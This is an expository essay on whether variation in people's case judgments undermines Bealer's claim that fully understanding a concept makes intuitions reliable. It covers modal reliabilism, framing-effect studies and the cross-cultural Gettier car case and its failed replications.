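# Do Varying Intuitions Undermine the Claim That Understanding a Concept Makes Judgment Reliable?

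## Intuitions and the claim that understanding a concept makes them reliable

Philosophers use the method of cases to test theories. They describe a situation, real or imagined, ask whether a concept such as knowledge or wrongness applies to it, and count the answer for or against a theory of that concept. The method is only as reliable as these answers. Some philosophers hold that anyone who fully understands a concept will tend to judge cases involving it correctly. Experimenters have since found that people's answers can differ between cultures and change with the order or wording of the cases, and the moral verdicts of language models shift in similar ways. How far these findings threaten the claim depends on its details, and its defenders have qualified it heavily.

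In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998), George Bealer adapts an example from Alvin Goldman. A driver passes mile after mile of what look like herds of sheep and comes to believe that there is a sheep in the pasture. The belief is justified, because everything looks normal, and it is also true. But the animals in view are white poodles that look just like sheep from that distance, and the one real sheep is hidden among them by chance. Bealer takes it to be clear that the driver does not know there is a sheep in the pasture. Such cases, in which a justified belief is true by luck, are called Gettier cases, after a 1963 paper by Edmund Gettier.

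Philosophers use such cases as counterexamples. Many once held that knowledge is justified true belief, which implies that anyone with a justified true belief has knowledge, in every possible situation. The sheep case yields two intuitions against this view: that the situation could occur, and that the driver in it would not know. The case doesn't need to have actually happened, because one possible exception is enough to refute a claim about what knowledge must be.

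In *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge*, Bealer (1996) describes the wider method as a cycle. Philosophers gather intuitions, criticize them in argument, build theories that systematize the ones that survive, test the theories against further intuitions, and repeat until the results begin to settle. Intuitions about concrete cases carry the most weight, much more than intuitions about general principles. Bealer includes goodness, duty, and knowledge among the subjects philosophy can investigate this way.

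### What an intuition is

George Bealer (1944–2025) was an emeritus professor at Yale. Daily Nous' *George Bealer (1944-2025)* (2025) highlights his work on concepts, properties, intuitions and the a priori, which is what people can know without relying on experience as evidence. He used "intuition" more narrowly than most people do. In *A Theory of the A Priori*, Bealer (1999) holds that to have an intuition that something is so is just for it to seem so. By "seem" he means a conscious episode, not a hedge. One example is the logical law that if P and Q are not both true, then at least one of them is false. On first reading, the law may seem neither true nor false. The intuition occurs when, after a moment's thought, it comes to seem true.

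An intuition in this sense is not a belief. Bealer believed many mathematical theorems because he had seen the proofs, though the theorems seemed to him neither true nor false. Conversely, the principle that every condition determines a set still seemed true to him, although he knew it leads to contradictions and so did not believe it. He compared this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one of two equal lines still looks longer to a person who has measured both.

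Guesses and hunches also differ from intuitions. Bealer points out that if someone hides a coin in one hand and asks you which, you might have a hunch that it is in the left, but it does not seem to you that it is. The hunch disappears as soon as you see the coin in the right hand, whereas a seeming can survive the discovery that it is false. Memory can also be mistaken for intuition. People have calculated or looked up that 25 squared is 625, but it does not strike them as true in the way a simple law of logic does.

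The last mark of an intuition is that its content seems necessary. People expect a house to fall when someone digs away the ground beneath it, but it does not seem to them that it *must* fall, since they can conceive of its staying put. By contrast, it seems that if P is true then P cannot fail to be true, and that this could not be otherwise. Bealer was unsure how to analyse this feature. He suggested, without committing himself, that when a person intuits something, it seems to them both that it is so and that it is necessarily so.

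He also denied that an intuition is an existing belief becoming conscious. In his example, a lecturer gives students with no training in logic the sentence "Necessarily, the number of planets is greater than seven" (he was counting nine planets). The sentence is false on one reading, since there might have been fewer planets, and true on another, since the number nine could not have been smaller than seven. Before the lecture, the students have no belief about this. The good ones come to see both readings, and only then form the belief.

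An intuition is therefore narrower than an answer to a question about a case. The answer is a case judgment, which a person may give because it expresses how things seem to them, because a teacher once gave the same answer, or because the form required them to tick a box.

### Modal reliabilism

The fact that philosophers treat intuitions as evidence does not make them evidence, since people also treat astrological charts as evidence. Bealer wanted to explain why intuitions are evidence, and he looked for the explanation in a connection between intuition and truth.

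He first ruled out a tie that holds merely because of the laws of nature. He imagined a creature that guesses at extremely difficult mathematical truths. Superior beings on a distant planet have worked these truths out by ordinary means, and they telepathically prompt the creature to guess correctly each time. The creature knows nothing of them. Its guesses are perfectly reliable as a matter of natural law, but guessing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true gives it no reason to believe the theorem. If that is right, reliability by natural law is not enough, and the tie has to be necessary.

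Modal reliabilism is the view that intuitions are evidence because they have a tie of this kind. ("Modal" refers to possibility and necessity.) In Bealer's formulation, there is some level of cognitive conditions good enough that, necessarily, if a person in those conditions built a theory from their intuitions, the theory would correctly sort most of those intuitions into true and false. He thought that conscious experience also passes this test, but guessing does not.

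Each qualification in this formula weakens the claim. Cognitive conditions include intelligence, attentiveness, memory and constancy, and the required quality may be beyond any individual person. Bealer found it plausible that people approach that quality only by working together, perhaps over generations, and he left open whether they will ever come close enough. He was more optimistic about elementary propositions, since ordinary thinkers already approximate the right conditions for those.

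The second qualification is that the claim concerns the truth of a whole theory built from intuitions. Single intuitions can be false, as the contradictions in set theory had already shown, and a good theory may reject some of the intuitions it was built from. The theory also need only be right for the most part. Bealer said "most" to allow for paradoxes that nobody can resolve and for the possibility that an imperfect grasp of a concept spoils some of a person's intuitions, but he ruled out the possibility that such spoiling is normal.

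A Harvard course handout, *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007), raises a difficulty about the middle part of the formula. If any theory counts as a theory built from one's intuitions, the view has absurd consequences, because people can build bad theories from good intuitions. If only the *right* theory counts, the definition seems to assume that the faculties people use to build theories, including reasoning and intuition, are legitimate sources of evidence. The formula needs a standard of good theorizing that does not already include trust in intuition, and it is hard to see where one would come from.

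### Possessing a concept

One way to explain a necessary tie between how things seem to people and how they are is to suppose, as Kurt Gödel perhaps did for mathematics, that the mind perceives abstract objects. Bealer thought he could explain the tie without supposing this. On his account, it follows from what it is to understand the concepts in question, so the explanation depends on what "understand" means.

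In a weak sense, a person possesses a concept "nominally" if they have beliefs, desires or other attitudes whose content includes it. The standard example, from the philosopher Tyler Burge, is a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He misunderstands the concept, because arthritis is a disease of the joints, but he still has beliefs about arthritis and so possesses the concept nominally. Burge's other example is a person who does not know whether a contract has to be in writing, and whose understanding is therefore incomplete rather than mistaken. Bealer adds a still weaker case. We often credit animals, children and members of other cultures with beliefs involving concepts that matter a great deal in our own thinking, and by our ordinary standards this can be appropriate even if nothing in their psychology corresponds closely to the concept.

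Determinate possession is full understanding of a concept. A person possesses a concept determinately if they possess it at least nominally, without misunderstanding or gaps, and not merely because others are willing to ascribe it to them. This definition is negative because it only requires the absence of defects. Bealer wanted a positive account, and he used an invented word to work towards one.

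A woman starts to use the word "multigon" in her journal without ever defining it. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and figures with a thousand sides, and the question of whether it applies to triangles and rectangles happens not to come up. Suppose that her word expresses a definite concept and that she possesses it determinately. Suppose also that being a multigon is one of two properties, both of which fit her past use: being a closed, straight-sided plane figure, or being such a figure with five or more sides. (Bealer's dictionary gave both as meanings of "polygon".)

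One day she asks herself whether a triangle or a rectangle could be a multigon. She is intelligent and attentive, and she fully understands the question. Bealer holds that it will seem to her that they could be if and only if her word picks out the first property. If it picks out the second, it will seem to her that they could not. If her intuitions failed to match the facts in this way, the right conclusion would be that she did not have a determinate concept or that her thinking was not in good order.

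This last move makes the connection between understanding and truth necessary. Bealer claims that we would not describe the woman as fully understanding the concept, and thinking clearly, if she got it wrong. He bases this on an intuition about the example, not on a prediction, drawn from observing competent people, that she will probably get it right. The Harvard handout asks whether the example establishes as much as Bealer wants, and whether the detail that she introduces the word through use helps his point or obscures the issue.

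In a companion example, a woman applies the word "chromic" to red, blue and purple but not to black or white, and she has never experienced grey. Her concept may already determine whether grey is chromic, though she cannot yet ask the question. Bealer then supposes that the laws of nature prevent her from ever experiencing grey, because every attempt to bring it about would kill her. He says she could still possess the concept determinately, since it is at least *possible*, in the widest sense, for her or someone in a matching situation to have the experience and then the correct intuition. A person can therefore fully understand a concept even if their present intuitions do not settle every question about it.

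### The full analysis

The obvious generalization from the multigon case is that people fully understand a concept when, in good conditions, they have correct intuitions about every test case. Bealer (2004) rejects this version in *The Origins of Modal Error*. A person might understand the concept but misjudge a case because they misunderstand another concept in its description. The definition could rule this out only by requiring that the person understand the other concept too, which would make it circular. Reliable intuitions may also depend on distinctions that nobody has drawn yet. Even in good conditions, a single intuition can be false until argument and theory correct it.

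He therefore changed both the kind of proposition being tested and the test itself. The most important propositions in the new version are property-identities, which state that one property is, or is not, the same as another. An example is that being a multigon is being a closed, straight-sided plane figure. The test is now what it is possible for a person to settle with a priori stability, rather than what the person *would* intuit, which depends on the questions asked and on how well the person is thinking at the time.

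Let *p* be a proposition and *m* a way of understanding it (fully, with gaps, mistakenly and so on). A person settles with a priori stability that *p* is true if there is some level of cognitive conditions and some stock of concepts for which two things hold:

1. At that level, and with those concepts, the person tries to elicit intuitions that bear on *p* and looks for a theory that systematizes them, and the theory affirms *p*.
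2. Necessarily, if the person does the same at any level at least as high, and with any stock of concepts that includes the first, the resulting theory again affirms *p*.

The person must understand *p* in way *m* throughout. The first part describes reaching an answer. The second requires that no improvement in thinking and no new concept would overturn it. Bealer (1998), in *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, illustrates how an early answer can fail the second part and so not be a priori stable. It might seem to someone that there could be a barber who shaves everyone who does not shave himself, and nobody else. With more intelligence, the same person might see immediately that there could be no such barber, since he would have to shave himself if and only if he did not.

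The final analysis identifies determinate understanding as the way of understanding, *m*, that has three properties. Each holds necessarily, and for every person who understands the proposition in way *m*:

- Correctness: for any proposition *p*, if it is possible for the person to settle with a priori stability that *p* is true, then *p* is true.
- Categorial completeness: for any true property-identity *p*, whether it affirms or denies that two properties are the same, it is possible for the person to settle with a priori stability that *p* has some true counterpart.
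- Noncategorial completeness: for any true proposition *p* that the person could believe, it is possible for the person to believe *p* while still understanding it in way *m*.

In all three, the person may be replaced by a counterpart who starts from qualitatively the same epistemic situation. Possessing a concept determinately then means determinately understanding some proposition that contains it.

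Correctness concerns the quality of intuitions. It covers every proposition, including verdicts on cases, and it rules out stable error, so any verdict that would survive all improvement is true. It implies nothing about verdicts that would not survive.

Categorial completeness concerns the quantity of intuitions, and the odd phrase about a counterpart is needed because of words like "water". No one can discover by reflection alone that water is H2O. But when people consider a twin earth, a planet outwardly just like ours where the liquid in the rivers has some other composition, it seems to them that the liquid there would not be water. They can work out by thought alone what general kind of thing water is, and therefore that *some* proposition playing the role of "water is H2O", for people in a situation like ours, is true.

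The complication disappears for many words. Bealer calls a term semantically stable if the speaker's surroundings don't contribute to its meaning, and he lists "know", "good" and "ought" among these terms. With such terms, a proposition's only counterpart is itself, so the clause becomes much stronger. It now means that if a person determinately understands a true property-identity, that person or a counterpart could settle it by intuition and theory.

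Noncategorial completeness concerns what intuition cannot reach. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell a beech from an elm. He may well have known that both are kinds of tree, but he lacked other true beliefs about them, and more reflection would not have helped. Bealer thinks that a person with a deficient understanding would eventually understand the concepts fully by learning more such truths, and that learning them would not change the understanding of someone who already does.

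Even in its strong form, completeness concerns property-identities, not every verdict on a case. The claim that knowing is *not* the same property as having a justified true belief is a negative property-identity, and on Bealer's view anyone who fully understands it could in principle determine whether it is true. It does not follow that such a person's first reaction to the driver and the poodles will be correct, or that every question about who knows what has an answer that reflection would settle on.

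Kim, one of the analysis's critics, took it to require that a person who possesses a concept have intuitions about its identity with every other concept. Bealer (1998), in *Concept Possession*, replied that the requirement is far weaker. It applies only to identities that the person already fully understands, and it need only be possible for the person to settle them, given as much added intelligence as there could be. If the person still could not settle them, Bealer would conclude that the person did not determinately possess the concepts. He accepted that if no stable answer to the continuum hypothesis (a famous question about the sizes of infinite sets) is possible, then nobody completely understands the concept of a set.

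Because the analysis allows so much idealization, it does little by itself to support the intuitions that people have now. As the Harvard handout observes, it vindicates them only if people now possess the relevant concepts determinately. For moral permissibility, the reasoning risks being circular, since our intuitions about it are evidence if they are reliable, and they are reliable if we fully understand it. Bealer's own arguments also rest on his intuitions about evidence and understanding, so he must already possess those concepts determinately. *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy*, a later reply, argues that even if the account were true, it would not secure his larger conclusion, because it would not follow that reflection on intuitions can answer the central questions of philosophy. These objections leave the definition of full understanding intact, but a defender of the case method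 must add the premise that actual people come reasonably close to satisfying it.

### Two claims about actual intuitions

Bealer did make some claims about actual people, including that their intuitions resist influence better than their beliefs do, which the philosopher Marcus William Hunt calls "implasticity". Bealer wrote that authority, cajoling and intimidation can readily weaken almost any belief, at least for a while, but seldom weaken an intuition, and he invited readers to test this on their own intuition that a favourite Gettier case could occur. He acknowledged that others think intuitions are rather plastic, but his claim was that intuitions as a family are less plastic than beliefs. He also held that experience cannot easily reverse a person's intuition while their understanding of the concepts stays the same, and that there is less room for such reversals as the person's thinking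 improves.

The other claim concerns psychology. By the 1990s, philosophers who distrusted intuition were citing psychologists such as Peter Wason and Richard Nisbett, as well as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had documented systematic errors in people's judgments of probability. Bealer answered that these studies tell us little about intuitions in his sense, which are intellectual seemings that present themselves as necessary. The researchers had used the word loosely, for something more like uncritical belief, and as far as he could determine, none of them had checked whether their subjects were having such seemings rather than guesses, hunches or ordinary beliefs. He granted that an experiment to check this would be delicate to design.

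He expected such experiments to find errors, but thought these would be minor compared with the broad agreement in people's intuitions about elementary concrete cases. He considered that agreement one of the most impressive general facts about human cognition. He also thought that no experiment could test the necessary tie between intuition and truth, because it holds only for thinkers in conditions that human beings have at best approximated.

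## What varying judgments could show about reliability

Experiments could show that people's actual judgments about cases are poor evidence, even if Bealer is right that no experiment can test a necessary tie between intuition and truth. Since the early 2000s, experimental philosophers have put philosophers' cases to ordinary people, usually in questionnaires, and found that the answers vary. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, sort the findings into heterogeneity, which includes demographic differences, and instability, which includes order and framing effects. The restrictionist challenge is the argument that these findings should limit the use of cases.

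### The argument and the replies to it

Nado, in *How To Think About Philosophical Methodology*, reconstructs an argument that runs through most versions of the challenge. With one hidden assumption made explicit (premise 2 below), it goes roughly as follows:

1. Case judgments vary with factors that are irrelevant to their truth, such as the order of the cases.
2. These case judgments express the intuitions that philosophers use as evidence, or at least are a good guide to them.
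3. If intuitions vary with factors that are irrelevant to their truth, they are unreliable.
4. Philosophers should not trust an unreliable source as evidence.
5. Therefore, philosophers should not trust intuitions about cases as evidence.

Some critics dispute premise 1 on experimental grounds. Several striking early findings failed to replicate, and some kinds of judgment have proved stable. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, nevertheless holds that most of the studies replicate fairly well. Nado adds that we can infer little about judgments about knowledge from the stability of judgments about free will, because the word "intuition" probably covers many different psychological processes.

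On the concept-divergence reply, premise 1 is also false, but the answers do differ. If two groups use "know" for different concepts, both can be right when one says that the driver among the poodles knows and the other says that he does not. Group membership then affects what an answer means, so it is relevant to whether the answer is true.

Premise 2 attracts the most replies. Bealer himself complained that researchers had not checked whether their subjects were having intuitions. Another reply is that questionnaires collect quick answers, while philosophers rely on considered ones. According to the expertise defense, the answers of untrained people are a poor guide to the intuitions of professionals. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch go further and deny that philosophers use intuitions as evidence at all, since philosophers give arguments for their verdicts. Nado replies that the premises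 of those arguments need support too, and that intuitions influence which arguments philosophers look for. A philosopher raised in another culture might have found the opposite conclusion intuitive, and then found good arguments for it.

Joanna Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, denies premise 3, because judgments can vary somewhat and still be reliable enough.

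Premise 4 may prove too much. Ernest Sosa points out that perception is also subject to illusion and bias, and that its flaws do not seem much milder than those of intuition. Timothy Williamson argues that we judge philosophical cases with the same abilities we use in everyday life to decide who knows what, so we cannot reject the philosophical judgments and keep the everyday ones. Bealer and Joel Pust argue that the challenge defeats itself, since a principle like premise 4 rests on intuition. This last problem mostly disappears if the critic challenges only some intuitions. As Nado notes, someone can use intuitions about evidence to criticize intuitions about right and wrong without contradiction.

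### What a difference in answers implies

Suppose 80% of one group answer yes to a question about a case, and 60% of a similar group answer yes when the case is worded differently. The numbers are invented. Assume that both wordings describe the same facts, that the question has one correct answer, and that the gap is not due to sampling error.

If 80% of people would say yes to the first wording and 60% would say yes to the second, at least 20% would say yes to the first and no to the second. The share who would change their answer could be much higher, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. It could be as high as 60%, with 40% going from yes to no and 20% from no to yes.

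The correct answer is the same under both wordings, which limits how accurate people can be on average:

| If the correct answer is | Correct under the first wording | Correct under the second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| No | 20% | 40% | 30% |

Whichever answer is correct, average accuracy on this question cannot exceed 70% if equal numbers of people see each wording. In general, if the shares who say yes under the two wordings are *a* and *b*, average accuracy is at most the larger of (*a* + *b*)/2 and 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2. This maximum depends on how divided people are under each wording as well as on the gap between the wordings. If the shares were 100% and 80%, the gap would still be 20 points, but average accuracy could reach 90%.

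The same ceiling applies if the 80% and the 60% come from two equally large cultural groups. But then nobody need be disposed to switch, and the average is a poor guide to any one person's reliability, since everyone who says yes is right if yes is correct. *Аргумент вариативности* (2019; the title means "the argument from variation") defends standing firm on such grounds. It argues that you may rationally keep a strong intuition when you have no good reason to think the people who disagree are better judges than you, worse ones or equally good ones. But the people on the other side may rationally do the same, even though at least one side is wrong.

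Stable judgments can be entirely right or entirely wrong. If everyone said yes under both wordings, accuracy would be 100% if yes were correct and 0% if it were not. Scientific American's *Intuitions, scientific methodology, and the challenge of not getting fooled* gives the example of a stationary Earth, which would have been a mistake even if everyone had once found it obvious. A group's answers can also be stable while its members disagree. In one of the studies that Demaree-Cotton collected, 56% of ethicists with doctorates agreed that saving people by killing someone is worse than saving them by letting someone die. The figure was the same whichever order the cases came in, so there was no sign of an order effect, but at most 56% of the ethicists can have been right.

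### How large the effects are

Demaree-Cotton responds to the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argued that moral intuitions subject to framing effects (which both take to include order effects) are unreliable, and so are not justified unless people can confirm them by inference. She agrees that inconsistency reveals error. A person who would call it wrong to divert a runaway trolley when the description mentions killing one, but not when it mentions saving five, must be mistaken under one of the descriptions. But she argues that a framing effect makes judgments unreliable only if it is likely enough that people would have given an inconsistent answer had only the frame changed.

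Demaree-Cotton estimates the chance that the order of the cases determined a participant's judgment by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, for example, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling, to a stranger in one version and to a friend in the other. 88% of participants judged the lie to the friend worse when the stranger version came first, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that the order determined a participant's judgment and a 78% chance that it made no difference.

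Demaree-Cotton did the same for the other studies of moral judgment that reported usable numbers. Where there was a significant effect, an average of 80% of judgments would have stayed the same, with a range from 60% to 96%. Including the comparisons that found no effect would have raised the average. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of too much error was a 45% chance of being wrong. Demaree-Cotton suggests that 80% is good enough for initial justification, though she admits her intuition about this is not very strong.

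She also expects framing to matter less outside these studies. Many of them use strange dilemmas in which the right answer is hard to see. Research on other topics has found weaker framing effects where people hold strong attitudes. A change of wording is unlikely to persuade many people that torturing a child is fine.

Her calculation is a good answer to anyone who infers directly from a framing effect that these judgments are unreliable, but it does not show that they are reliable. Her method assumes that nobody switches against the general trend. If some people do, the difference between two groups understates the share of people who would switch. In the car example, that share could be anywhere from 22% to 46%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that studies which show each person only one version cannot accurately measure the extent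 of the effects. They gave the same people both versions and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

A more basic problem is that 80% stability is not 80% accuracy. If 20% of people switch, they are right under one wording and wrong under the other, which adds 10 points to average accuracy. The 80% who do not switch could all be right or all be wrong. Average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 90%. One trolley case in her own collection shows how far apart the two measures can be. In one order 32% of participants judged that the agent should not turn the trolley, and in the other order 68% did. By her method 64% of the judgments are stable, but average accuracy is exactly 50%, whichever answer is correct. (She gives this study less weight because it had only 25 participants in each order.)

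Counting verdicts can also miss a change in how strongly people hold them. James Andow's *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that even if framing rarely changes what people find intuitive, its effect on the strength of their intuitions is in itself a problem for moral philosophy. Outside the laboratory, several influences may act at once. If three influences each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgment, the chance that none of them did would be only about half. Demaree-Cotton raised this worry herself and said that nobody had yet studied how such influences combine.

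Finally, philosophers use many case judgments together. Suppose a philosopher tests a theory against ten cases and has a 90% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the rest. The chance of judging all ten correctly is about 35%, or about 11% if the chance for each case is 80%. Because one counterexample refutes a claim about every possible case, one mistaken verdict can lead someone to reject a true theory. Bealer's method offers some protection because it lets theorists discard an intuition that fits badly with the others, but they then need a way to tell which ones to discard.

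### Weinberg's argument about undetected error

Jonathan Weinberg bases his version of the challenge on this need. In a 2007 paper, he calls a source of evidence "hopeful" to the extent that people can detect and correct its errors, and "hopeless" if they cannot. He argues that nobody should trust a hopeless source, and that intuitions, as philosophers use them, are hopeless. His argument does not need premise 3, because a source might be right most of the time and still leave its users unable to tell when it is wrong. Joshua Alexander and Weinberg say explicitly in *The “unreliability” of epistemic intuitions* (2014) that the issue is trustworthiness, and that baseline accuracy is not sufficient for it.

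Perrin, in *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard*, sets out the four marks by which Weinberg recognizes a hopeful source:

- External corroboration: other sources can check it, as touch can check sight.
- Internal coherence: it gives the same results at different times and to different people.
- Detectable margins: its users can tell when it is likely to fail. People know not to trust their eyes in the dark.
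- Theoretical illumination: there is a scientific account of how it works.

Weinberg thinks philosophers' intuitions do badly on all four. There may be nothing outside philosophy to check them against, and people from different backgrounds have given different answers about Gettier cases. Philosophers have no standard way to report how tentative an intuition is, or to tell when a thought experiment has become too strange to judge. Nobody has a working theory of where the intuitions come from. He exempts logic and mathematics from this criticism, because people there regularly check one sort of intuition against another.

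Perrin objects that perception fails most of these tests too. A colour-blind man and his friend disagree about the colour of a fire engine, but we do not conclude that sight is hopeless. People confirm predictions about the world by looking at the results, so they use perception to check perception. They also trusted their eyes long before anyone had a science of vision. *A Modest Response to Empirical Skepticism About Intuitions* (2014) offers a rival principle and argues that it explains how we actually trust evidence better than Weinberg's does.

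The point about the history of vision is good and makes theoretical illumination look like too demanding a requirement. But the fire engine example supports Weinberg. We can test the man's colour vision, measure the light that the engine reflects, and explain why he sees brown. If two people disagree about whether the driver among the poodles knows, there is no comparable test for which of them has the defect.

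Nado defends the more modest conclusion that philosophers should look for ways to reduce the biases that experiments uncover, or use other evidence where they cannot. This conclusion requires only evidence of *some* bias, and philosophers can accept it without giving up intuition. Nado compares philosophy with science. Scientists accept that ordinary observation gives people knowledge, but they still use double-blind trials and several observers because professional research requires fewer errors than daily life does. Nado argues that philosophers also have the time and resources to do better. In their recent book *Standing Up for Philosophy*, Weinberg and Alexander acknowledge that experimental philosophers have long struggled to say clearly what pessimistic conclusion their findings support, and they argue for reforming philosophers' methods.

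### From ideal conditions to actual ones

None of this directly refutes modal reliabilism, which is about thinkers in ideal conditions. Those conditions include constancy, so people whose verdicts change with the wording do not meet them at the time. Refuting the view would require showing that no improvement in thinking, however great, would make people's judgments reliable, and a study of actual people cannot show that.

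The findings threaten the further claim that ordinary thinkers already come close to these conditions when a case is simple. Suppose that 80% of people denied that the driver has knowledge under one wording of the sheep case, and 60% under another. A defender could say that many of these people were not thinking well enough, that many do not fully understand the concept of knowledge, or that the case is harder than it looks. Any of these answers would protect Bealer's guarantee but make it less useful as support for the intuitions philosophers have now. Calling the case hard is also risky because, if philosophers count a case as simple only when people agree about it, the claim that people agree about simple cases is true by definition.

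A single shift of this size would not refute Bealer's claim, because the claim is about most intuitions and allows for exceptions. Frequent shifts in textbook cases would be much harder to reconcile with it.

Alexander Sarch argues in *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy* that Bealer's theory of concept possession could be true without vindicating philosophers' practice of appealing to intuitions. This objection would remain even if every judgment were stable. Sarch is attacking what Bealer (1996) calls the autonomy of philosophy, which Bealer elsewhere describes as "qualified". According to Bealer, this autonomy and philosophy's authority together place significant limits on science. Sarch also argues that the theory of concept possession itself faces serious problems.

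### Five explanations of a varying judgment

How much a particular result threatens the claim that people come close to Bealer's conditions depends on why the judgment varied. There are at least five possible explanations:

1. *Poor conditions for judging.* A tired participant skims the sheep case, misses the detail that the visible animals are poodles, and says that the driver knows. The same person would have noticed the poodles if the description had begun with them.
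2. *A different question understood.* Some studies change the person who must act from "John" to "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this leaves the moral facts unchanged, because readers know a lot about their own motives and abilities and nothing about John's.
3. *A different concept.* One group might use "know" for any confident true belief, and another might also require that the belief not be true by luck. They would then answer differently about the driver without disagreeing about him.
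4. *Defective grasp of a shared concept.* Someone who wrongly thinks that a contract must be in writing denies that two people who agreed a sale aloud have made one. They have the ordinary concept of a contract, but misapply it.
5. *A response that expresses no intuition.* A participant who has no view about the driver ticks the first box on the form, and would have ticked "no" if the boxes had been in the other order.

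It can be hard to tell which explanation is correct. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow 2017) reports an experiment in which 204 people considered two ways of saving five lives at the cost of one: diverting a trolley, and pushing a bystander off a bridge to stop it. Andow asked whether the fact that the act would save five people counted in its favour. This fact is the same in both cases, but 20% of participants gave inconsistent answers about it. They may have been confused about what matters morally, or they may have taken "counts in favour" to mean something closer to "makes it right" and so answered a question Andow did not mean to ask.

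Horvath finds it implausible that people have different concepts merely because they disagree about a few unusual cases. He thinks it more likely that some of them are misapplying a concept they share. He also points out that different concepts are a poor explanation of order effects, since a person whose answer depends on whether a case comes first or second presumably does not switch concepts of knowledge with the order. A defender cannot easily dismiss awkward answers as expressing no intuition, either. Horvath notes that people usually cannot tell by introspection whether their answer expresses a genuine intuition, and that this is as true of philosophers as of students answering questionnaires.

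If participants understood a different question, used a different concept or had no intuition, their answers are little evidence of how reliable intuitions are. Varying answers are more damaging if they result from poor conditions or a defective grasp of the concept. Bealer's guarantee would still hold, but the answers would suggest that actual people are further from meeting its terms than he thought. Bealer would trace any lasting error to one of these two deficiencies, as he does in the multigon example. To explain actual results this way, a defender needs independent evidence of the deficiency, such as a failed comprehension question. Otherwise the only evidence that people misunderstood the concept is the answer the defender wants to explain away.

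## Cultural differences in judgments about knowledge and reference

Experimental philosophers first argued for demographic differences using a Gettier case about a car. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that most American students of European descent said the character in the case lacked knowledge, while most of their classmates of Asian descent said the character had it. Other researchers have not been able to reproduce this result. In 2004, Nichols, Stich and two other colleagues published a similar result about what names refer to, which has been reproduced much more reliably.

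### The car case

Students at Rutgers University in New Jersey read a story about Bob and his friend Jill. Jill drove a Buick for years, so Bob believes that her car is American. He does not know that someone stole the Buick, or that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students then chose whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

Of the 66 Western students, 49 (74%) answered, as most philosophers would, that Bob only believes it. Only 10 of the 23 East Asian students (43%) agreed, as did 9 of the 23 students whose families came from the Indian subcontinent (39%).

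Weinberg, Nichols and Stich had predicted the East Asian result from the finding by the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues that East Asians tend to sort things by similarity, whereas Westerners pay more attention to causes. Bob closely resembles an ordinary person who knows something, since he has good evidence and his belief is true. He differs only in that the car that gave him his evidence is no longer the car that makes his belief true, which is a causal difference. The researchers had made no such prediction for the South Asian students, and analysed their answers only after seeing the East Asian ones.

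They also reported a difference between Western and East Asian students on a second story, in which a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that, without his knowing it, he is always right about the temperature. 32% of Western students said that Charles knows the temperature, compared with 12% of East Asian students. In one variant, the elders of the community send scientists to do the rewiring, and in another, everyone on the island has the same ability. Neither variant produced a significant difference between the groups, which the researchers took as a sign that East Asians give more weight to the community. But the samples were too small to support this. In the elders variant, the figures were 35% and 25%, with only 20 East Asian students, and only ten Western students judged the island variant. With groups this small, a real difference of ten points could easily fail to reach significance.

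The car result was fragile for the same reason. If two of the 13 East Asian students who said Bob had knowledge had answered differently, the majority would have switched. The researchers also compared several groups on several stories, which made it more likely that at least one comparison would show a large gap by chance.

Some answers did not vary. Almost nobody in any group thought that a man who has a "special feeling" about a coin toss, and happens to be right, knows how the coin will land. Even in 2001, the researchers suggested that people everywhere might share some core ideas about knowledge.

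### The failed replications

Hamid Seyedsayamdost and a group led by Jennifer Nagel were the first to report that they could not find the difference. In both studies, most East Asians and most Westerners denied that Bob knows. But Kim and Yuan point out in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition* that neither study closely copied the original. Seyedsayamdost worked mainly in Britain, and in one of his four data sets he changed the American cars to Japanese ones. Nagel's group worked in Canada, with only 21 East Asian participants. They added a third answer, "unclear", and participants judged 16 other cases before this one.

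Kim and Yuan therefore kept the original story and the original two answers, and surveyed students in person at Yale, another university in the northeastern United States. Of the 82 East Asian students, 85.4% said that Bob only believes, as did 86.2% of the 58 white students. Both groups were about equally confident. It made little difference whether the East Asian students had grown up speaking English (87% denied knowledge) or another language (84%), which counts against the objection that they had lived in the United States too long to differ from their classmates. The same objection would also apply to the students at Rutgers.

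With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 12 percentage points. The Yale results are therefore compatible with a small cultural difference, but not with one near the original 31 points. Kim and Yuan conclude that the evidence against the original effect is overwhelming. This seems right for the car case and for students at American universities, but it leaves open what people in Asia would say in their own languages.

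### What people mean by "knew"

In *Knowledge, intuition, and culture*, Stich accepts that his early study had several problems and that others could not replicate it. He and the philosopher Edouard Machery looked for weaknesses in all the studies up to that point. Some had small samples, and nearly all had tested people in North America, in English. Researchers had also rarely asked whether participants thought the belief was justified. Someone who thinks Bob should have checked which car Jill drives now may deny that he knows, but for a reason unrelated to Gettier's point.

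The remaining weakness was that "know" can mean "feel sure", as when a baseball fan says that Fred "knew" his team would win, but it lost. Philosophers call this protagonist projection, because the speaker describes the situation as it looked to the person in it. A participant who says in this sense that Bob knows is not disagreeing with the philosophers.

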